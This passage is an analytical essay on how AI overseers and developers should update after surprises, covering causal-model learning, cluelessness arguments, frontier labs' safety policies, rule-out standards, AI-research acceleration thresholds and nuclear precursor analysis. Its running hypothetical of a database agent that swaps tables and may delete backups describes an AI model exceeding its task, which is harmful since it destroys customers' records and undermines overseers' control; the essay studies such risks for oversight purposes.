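Whether waiting helps also depends on what the overseer's choice lets them observe. *Unintended Consequences* models a decision maker who is unsure which of several causal models is true. A causal model is a set of equations describing how some things depend on others, and so what would happen if someone intervened. In each period she intervenes, observes some of the results and updates her beliefs.

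1. She rules out every model on which those results had no chance of occurring.
2. If any model she believed possible survives, she conditionalises as usual.
3. If none survives, she switches to a fallback, which is another set of probabilities over the remaining models, and conditionalises that.

The third step covers evidence that had a probability of zero, which conditionalisation can't handle. Formally, she has a separate probability distribution for every set of models that might remain. They have to fit together, so that if F″ is part of F′ and F′ is part of F,

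P(F″ | F) = P(F″ | F′) × P(F′ | F).

If she gave F′ no credence beforehand, both sides of this condition are zero whatever her fallback is, so the condition doesn't tie the fallback to her original beliefs. The paper treats the fallback as an analyst's description of how she would react, and she doesn't need to know it herself. The model can therefore describe an overseer who is certain that N is impossible and then sees it, but it doesn't determine what she should believe next.

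Its main result concerns steady states. A decision maker is in a steady state if her action is best according to her beliefs and what she observes after taking it doesn't change those beliefs. The tribe that prays every morning to make the sun rise is in a steady state. It values a morning of prayer and sunrise at 9, and expects 0 if it doesn't pray. Its false model and the true one both predict a sunrise after prayer, and differ only about mornings without prayer. The tribe could discover its mistake by skipping prayer for one day, but sees no reason to try.

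The paper contrasts them with a colonial governor in India who pays a bounty for dead cobras. In his model, the snake population ranges from 0 to 2. Each level lowers the payoff by 2, and running the scheme lowers it by 1. He expects a population of 1 without a bounty, for a payoff of −2, and 0 with one, for a payoff of −1. But people start breeding cobras for the money, some escape, and the population rises to 2. The payoff is −5, which his model can't explain. He adopts the correct model and withdraws the bounty.

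The governor was as certain as the tribe and no more curious. He learned because his preferred action was the one for which the two models made different predictions. This difference matters to an overseer considering a pause. If the overseer pauses the agent permanently, the records will stay safe whether the agent is dangerous or harmless. The pause may be right, but months without an accident are no evidence for it. An overseer who pauses the agent should therefore keep testing it on a copy of the database.

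If chance plays no part and the true model is among those the decision maker could fall back on, her beliefs must eventually settle, because there are finitely many models and every change of mind eliminates at least one. When outcomes depend partly on chance, her beliefs may never settle. Suppose an overseer believes that one of two filters catches 75% of bad merges and the other 50%, but doesn't know which is which. In fact both catch 50%. Whichever filter the overseer uses, they eventually conclude from the results that the other is better, so they keep switching forever. More data won't help until someone thinks of the possibility that the filters are equally good.

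### Choosing a test for what it might reveal

The basic model gives no value to discoveries outside the decision maker's beliefs, so the paper adds two quantities. One is the chance ξ(a) that action a leads to a surprise she can't explain. The other is v*, her best guess at the value of learning something she can't foresee. The value of the action is then

ξ(a) × v* + (1 − ξ(a)) × (expected payoff now + δ × value of the best choice next time),

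where δ, between 0 and 1, discounts the future. After each observation she also revises the chances of surprise.

An overseer could use the formula to choose tests. Suppose the overseer has time for one test on a copy of the database. An ordinary nightly job has a 4% chance of a surprise, matching the missing mass in the earlier example, and otherwise provides information worth £300. A job with a corrupted table has a 15% chance of a surprise but otherwise provides information worth only £100, because such tables are rare. If a surprise is worth £2,000, the ordinary job is worth 0.04 × 2,000 + 0.96 × 300 = £368, and the job with the corrupted table is worth 0.15 × 2,000 + 0.85 × 100 = £385.

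The overseer doesn't need a precise value for v*, because the corrupted table is the better test whenever v* is above about £1,850. If repeated tests of this kind reveal nothing and the chance of a surprise falls to 5%, another is worth only £195. The overseer should then return to the ordinary job or devise a different unusual job.

The formula is weak because it gives every surprise the same value, wherever it happens. Discovering that the agent deletes backups is useful on a copy but could be ruinous on the live database. An overseer should use a separate v* for each setting and subtract the expected damage. The resulting v* for the live database could well be negative, which would make a high chance of surprise a reason not to act.

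### When options can't be compared

DiGiovanni (2025) argues in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* that with some goals, unawareness leaves no way to rank the options. One such goal is that of impartial altruists, who want the best outcome for everyone, however distant in space or time. *Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni, 2026) sets out the argument in three premises.

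1. To prefer A to B on impartial grounds, you need reason to expect that an idealised version of yourself, able to add up all the consequences, would give A the higher expected value.
2. If your understanding of the consequences is too coarse, you have no such reason.
3. Everyone's understanding of the total consequences of any action is that coarse.

It follows that nobody has an impartial justification for preferring any action to any other. In this view, the value of an action is a range that covers every plausible way of filling in the missing detail. Two actions are incomparable if each is better than the other under some of these ways, which is different from being equally good. If continuing and pausing were equally good, an extra £10 a night for pausing would make pausing better. But with that £10 added, the four estimates in the table would still disagree about which is better.

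Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill see no fundamental difference between unawareness and ordinary uncertainty, since people who lack information can still weigh the possibilities. DiGiovanni replies that under ordinary uncertainty people can at least specify the outcomes they are weighing. His objection applies to Steele and Stefánsson's policy-maker, who assigns a single value to everything she can't describe. He also rejects the idea that unforeseen effects cancel out, because discovering one effect changes what we should expect of the others.

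In August 2026, the EA Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do the most good they can, held a competition for replies to the argument. Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report in *Results* that it drew 76 essays and that the judges awarded prizes without significantly changing their minds. DiGiovanni was one of the three judges, so their verdict is weak evidence that the argument withstood the replies.

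Elliott Thornley argued that someone who accepts sets of probabilities can still rule out many actions. If an action isn't best on any probability distribution in the set, then under standard assumptions some random mixture of other actions beats it on all of them. In the database case, suppose staff kept the old table for only one day, which would save £265 a night and reduce the cost of destroyed records to £5,000. No single option beats this half-measure on all four estimates. But continuing on three nights in eight, chosen at random, and restricting on the other five is worth £16.25 a night more than the half-measure, whatever the risk.

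Jesse Clifton, another judge, doubts that people with imprecise probabilities have to prefer such mixtures. He also thinks that being best under one distribution is weak support for an action, since the same action may be terrible under another. This second point applies to the overseer too, because continuing is best at 2.4% but loses £600 a night at 11%.

Magnus Vinding objects that adding a single estimate to the set can abruptly change the result under maximality, and he proposes degrees of preference instead. One of his measures divides the difference between the midpoints of two options' ranges by the sum of the ranges' half-widths. Restricting ranges from −£70 to £102 and continuing from −£600 to £260, so restricting leads continuing by (16 + 170)/(86 + 430), or 0.36. It also leads pausing by 0.19. But without the 11% estimate, continuing leads restricting by 0.05, so this measure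 too depends on who decides which estimates belong in the set. Clifton similarly complains that the boundaries of such sets are hopelessly fuzzy.

A third reply is to leave out whatever one can't assess. *Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, a pseudonym, 2026) defends setting aside every person for whom it is indeterminate which option is better, and deciding on behalf of the rest. DiGiovanni found the essay persuasive in some respects but doubts that the method will guide action, because a donation may clearly help some people in the far future and clearly harm others. An overseer using the method would consider the customers whose records are at stake and ignore any effect on the global development of AI, which most overseers already do because it is their job.

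### Does the argument reach an overseer?

Richard Ngo objects that people are also unaware of many things when they make simple everyday decisions, yet presumably aren't clueless about those decisions. DiGiovanni answers that the cases differ in degree. People can trust their comparisons if they understand the mechanisms at work and have succeeded with similar problems before. The comparisons fail once they depend on arbitrary choices about the missing detail. He says his argument undermines only impartial altruism and other very far-reaching values, and leaves rules such as honesty in place.

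The database overseer is mostly on the safe side of that line, because the job is to protect one company's records over the next few months, databases are well understood, and there are 300 logged runs. The four estimates disagree about whether continuing is better than pausing, so the overseer faces the same kind of incomparability on a small scale. But creation dates, backups and five nights of inquiry can reduce that disagreement, whereas no test can show how an action will affect people in a thousand years.

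A narrow remit doesn't always give an overseer this advantage. Someone judging whether a new model could contribute to a catastrophe within a year has a specific harm to assess and a short horizon, but may understand the mechanisms poorly and have no record of success to rely on. The estimates could still be far apart when the decision is due. A regulator can tell overseers to count only harm to customers, which lets them compare their options. But if the regulator defends that instruction as best for the world as a whole, DiGiovanni's argument applies in full to that defence.

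## What developers and regulators do after a surprise

Overseers at AI companies and regulators usually follow written rules on when to reassess risk after a surprise, what margin to keep and which risks to consider. Each of the main rules settles some of the questions on which the four positions differ, though none contains a formula for changing a probability.

Three companies have published policies on the most severe risks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework reached its third version in September 2025. The EU and California have also issued public rules. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. California's SB 53 is a law that took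 effect in January 2026. OpenAI (2026) has published a separate framework explaining how its practices fit the EU code and SB 53.

| Rules | What triggers a new assessment | Safety margin | Risks not on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A report every 3–6 months, and an extra analysis for a "significantly more capable" model | No number since 2024 | The named threats are a minimum |
| OpenAI | A deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a danger threshold | No number | Outside the main categories until they meet five criteria |
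| Google DeepMind | Regular tests of its strongest models | An alert level below each critical level | The framework covers named capabilities |
| EU Code | Grounds to think the safety case is "materially undermined", and every six months for top models | The company sets and explains one | The company must look for further risks |
| SB 53 | A new or substantially modified model | None specified | The law covers "foreseeable" risks of listed kinds |

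Most of these triggers concern new models, not new discoveries about old ones. If a model that Anthropic had already analysed did something like run 301, its capabilities would not have increased, so neither of the policy's triggers for an extra analysis would clearly apply. Anthropic could then wait months, until its next regular report, to cover the discovery. The EU Code handles this better because it requires a company to update its report on a model when it has reason to think its argument for the model's safety no longer holds. The Code's examples of such reasons include near misses as well as serious incidents. Companies must also state in advance the foreseeable conditions under which the argument would fail.

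SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Only the kinds of incident listed in the law count, and most involve injury, death or a sharply increased risk of catastrophe. The false tip to the Philadelphia police doesn't obviously qualify. The word "foreseeable" excludes less than it seems to, because lawyers usually ask what a reasonable developer could have foreseen, not what the developer in question had thought of.

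The margins protect against a different problem from the one N poses. Anthropic's first policy required it to test with a sixfold buffer in scale, so that a somewhat larger model wouldn't cross a danger threshold before the next tests. It dropped the number in October 2024 because the science of evaluation couldn't support a precise one, and Anthropic (2026) admits that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the buffer. Even a reliable buffer would have covered only models that were better than expected at something already on the list, leaving no reserve for "something not on this list".

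OpenAI's framework shows how a rule can exclude unlisted risks. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a capability qualifies only if its danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. A capability that nobody has named can't be measured, so it doesn't qualify. Mowshowitz makes this one of his main objections in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. The framework does cover updates that bring unexpectedly large gains, so it allows for a surprising increase in a known capability more readily than for a new kind of capability.

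Anthropic can in principle add new risks to its list, since each report must explain how the company chose which catastrophic risks to assess. But the August 2026 report left cyberattacks out of its core threats, even though that summer's surprises included break-ins to real computer systems. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, finds the omission odd.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) directly addresses unknown risks. It claims that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely", a catch-all with its probability expressed in words, and bases this partly on experience with earlier models. It also claims that "threat modeling is sufficient", which it discusses in about two pages.

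None of the five sets of rules automatically widens the margin after a surprise, though someone who treats a surprise as evidence of further gaps would want that. The EU Code comes closest, because it requires open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour.

### Ruling a danger out

In October 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests chosen in advance and required itself to make an affirmative case that each model was sufficiently far from the danger thresholds. Under this rule-out standard, the stricter safeguards apply unless the company can show that a model lacks the dangerous capability.

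The standard made a difference in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, which adds stronger protections against theft of the model and misuse for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model crossed the threshold for these protections, but said it could no longer clearly rule this out the way it had for every earlier model. In one trial, people using Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high on plans for acquiring a biological weapon as people with only the internet. OpenAI reasoned similarly that July, when it applied its safeguards for high biological capability to ChatGPT agent without definitive evidence that the system had reached that level.

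Suppose evaluators think there is a 20% chance that a model has the capability. A company that has to rule the capability out would add safeguards, while one that waits for proof would not. The standard moves the burden of proof, but it doesn't fix how low the probability must be. If one company accepts 1% and another accepts 10%, they will treat a model at 5% differently, and both can say they followed the rule. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes a related complaint that OpenAI's policy generally sets no level of assurance for its safeguards.

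The standard also requires the company to rule danger out, so missing tests count against it. This is the best argument for the standard, because if safeguards required proof of danger instead, a company that tested less would be less likely to find a reason to add them. However, an overseer can only try to rule out a capability that someone has named. Before run 301, nobody would have asked the database overseer to rule out table swaps.

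By February 2026, Anthropic was finding it hard to rule out another threshold, for automating AI research. It determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that ruling it out required judgements "more subjective than we would like". Rather than rely on those judgements alone, it published a report on the risk of sabotage. In its Risk Report that month, Anthropic made the wider case that the risk from automated research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report didn't adequately support that claim.

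### A threshold met by expectation

The current policy defines that threshold as either a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to AI doing the research. Doubling the pace means making two years of progress in one. If effective scale (computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) normally grows ninefold in a year, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) at double the pace. The baseline is either the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI or the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models, whichever is faster.

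In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that an overall speedup above two seemed plausible.

METR had read the private version and calculated from its figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It thought "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), most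 of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed it.

So the two sides disagreed less about the estimate than about how to report it. An overseer who writes "below 2" when the estimate is 1.97 presents a best guess as if it ruled out 2 or more, and readers can't tell how close the company is to having to act.

METR separately assessed the pace of progress since October 2025, using more data, including scores for unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, on a composite of many benchmarks, Anthropic's progress since then was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models reduced the figure to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier progress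 had been understated.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up. If the overall pace was 1.9 times the old rate, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times. That does not necessarily put Anthropic below its threshold, since AI has to account for only a substantial part of the doubling. The evaluators ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but one researcher at the company thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

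An interval from 1.5 to 2.8 includes values below and above 2, so a company can neither prove a doubling nor rule one out. The result therefore depends on the burden of proof. Under Anthropic's current text, the threshold is met "if we determine" that it is, so uncertainty alone doesn't trigger it, although it would have under a strict rule-out standard.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's public report that the threshold had already been crossed. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and didn't see the redacted evidence. Part of her argument is a consistency check. Doubling overall progress through better algorithms alone would require algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. If researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, labour would have to speed up by the square of that, or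 four to nine times. She raises this to about ten times because new ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff reported a similar speed-up, twelvefold, in informal polls, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, basing this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, it had published its assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this conclusion uncertain. The two statements are compatible because Anthropic need only "observe or expect" a doubling for the policy to apply.

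This resembles Awareness Reflection, the principle that an overseer who expects to raise an estimate later should raise it now. It is also sensible, because benchmarks measure research that has already happened. Zinner points out that Anthropic acknowledged in its 2 November filing that it had previously failed to identify an acceleration until afterwards.

However, outsiders can check an observation more easily than an expectation. METR could not publish forecasts of future models' results, among other material. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of what might slow the acceleration. The company's responsible scaling officer, Sam McCandlish, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them on the grounds that the material was commercially sensitive.

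Readers at least know that something is missing, unlike the restaurant customers who have never heard of hygiene grades. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. METR had weaker terms for an earlier, lighter review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although Anthropic made no redactions.

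It isn't clear what Anthropic must do when the threshold is met by expectation. The policy requires outside review of a heavily redacted report if the report covers a model that crosses the threshold, but Anthropic has not said that any existing model does. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November so that safety measures could keep up. The policy lets Anthropic pause whenever it sees fit, but meeting this threshold doesn't by itself require a pause.

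### How a nuclear regulator recalculates

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has analysed near misses since 1979 through its accident sequence precursor programme. Plant operators must report certain failures and shutdowns, and the commission's analysts look for events that could have led to damage to a reactor's core. Their model of each plant links pumps, valves, generators and operators' actions into sequences that end in core damage. For each event, they mark whatever failed as failed in the model, leave everything else at its usual failure rate, and recalculate the probability of core damage. An event counts as a precursor if that probability is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand.

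The database overseer could do the same for permanent loss of records. Suppose this requires four things to happen on the same job, with these invented probabilities, each assuming that the earlier ones have happened:

1. The agent uses N (0.10).
2. It works from an out-of-date copy (0.20).
3. The record count fails to reveal the damage (0.90).
4. Nobody notices before staff delete the good backup (0.05).

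The probability of permanent loss on an ordinary night is 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.0009, or about 1 in 1,100. Suppose the agent uses N with an out-of-date copy and somebody notices in time to prevent permanent loss. Given the first two steps, the probability of permanent loss was 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.045, or 4.5%. A log that recorded only the outcome would not include that risk.

This method is conditionalisation, so it works only if the model already contains the accident sequence. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a deep cavity into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Analysts had to work out how such damage might lead to an accident, and needed more than two years to reach a preliminary result. They eventually estimated that this and other faults at the plant had added about 0.006 to the probability of core damage over a year.

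Regulators can also use the record of precursors to test the whole list. In 1982, the programme's first report used events from 1969 to 1979 to estimate a core-damage rate of between about 1 in 600 and 1 in 220 per reactor-year. The leading risk study of the 1970s had put it at about 1 in 20,000. The industry disputed the higher figures, but a gap that large is a reason to ask what the models left out.

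AI developers have already had events that could be analyzed this way. Anthropic revised its earlier rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons after discovering that a classifier (an automatic filter for dangerous requests) had left a gap for eleven months, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A nuclear analyst would calculate how much such a gap had raised the probability of an accident over those months. Anthropic rates risk in words such as "very low" and "low", so readers can't tell from the revision how much risk the gap added.

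Estimating the risk of an attack would require the rate of dangerous requests, the share that other safeguards would have stopped, and the chance that a successful request leads to an attack. Developers may know the rate of requests and can test the other safeguards, but they would have to rely mostly on experts' judgement for the chance of an attack. Nuclear reactors also change slowly, and the disaster to avoid is obvious and the same for all of them, whereas an AI company may replace its model within months, before anyone has collected failure rates for the old one. A safeguard that fails against one model may also fail against several others at the same time.

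Filling some of these gaps requires no new science. The commission's staff can examine an event and publish their conclusions without the operator's permission. They also receive reports of failures that hurt nobody, whereas California's incident rules mostly cover much more serious events.

### Fixed triggers or discretion

Fixed triggers make it harder for a company to choose a convenient estimate. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the early versions of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pausing if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. In February 2026, Anthropic separated its own plans from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and said it could not commit to the industry-wide measures alone. It argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

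The company then revised the research threshold in April and again in July. The July version clarified that the threshold is not met if AI merely offsets a slowdown from other causes. That reading is defensible, because the overall trend might then continue without accelerating. But the company rewrote the definition only a few months before deciding whether the threshold had been met, so it is hard for outsiders to tell whether the new definition is better or just more convenient for the company.

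Fixed rules can also cause problems. Anthropic found that a three-month deadline led staff to prioritize frequent tests over good ones, so it extended the deadline to six months. It abandoned predefined tests because they might miss emerging risks or be stricter than the actual risk required. Its lists of required controls proved too rigid for future models. The case for discretion is strongest for unforeseen options, because nobody can write a specific trigger for something they haven't thought of.

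Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, asks for laws that include risk assessments, embedded evaluators and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors without human researchers. The laws would bind Anthropic, where he is chief executive, as well as its competitors, which would answer the objection to pausing alone.

A regulator could set a fixed rule for when a developer must reassess risk, but leave the new estimate to judgement. For example, the developer might have to write a reassessment within, say, 30 days of seeing any behaviour that doesn't fit the categories in its last risk report. The database overseer's form would need only one extra box for this. Staff would still disagree about what counts as new, and a company could avoid reassessments by making its categories very broad. Outside reviewers would therefore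 need to see the categories before testing began, and later a sample of the runs that staff had sorted into them.
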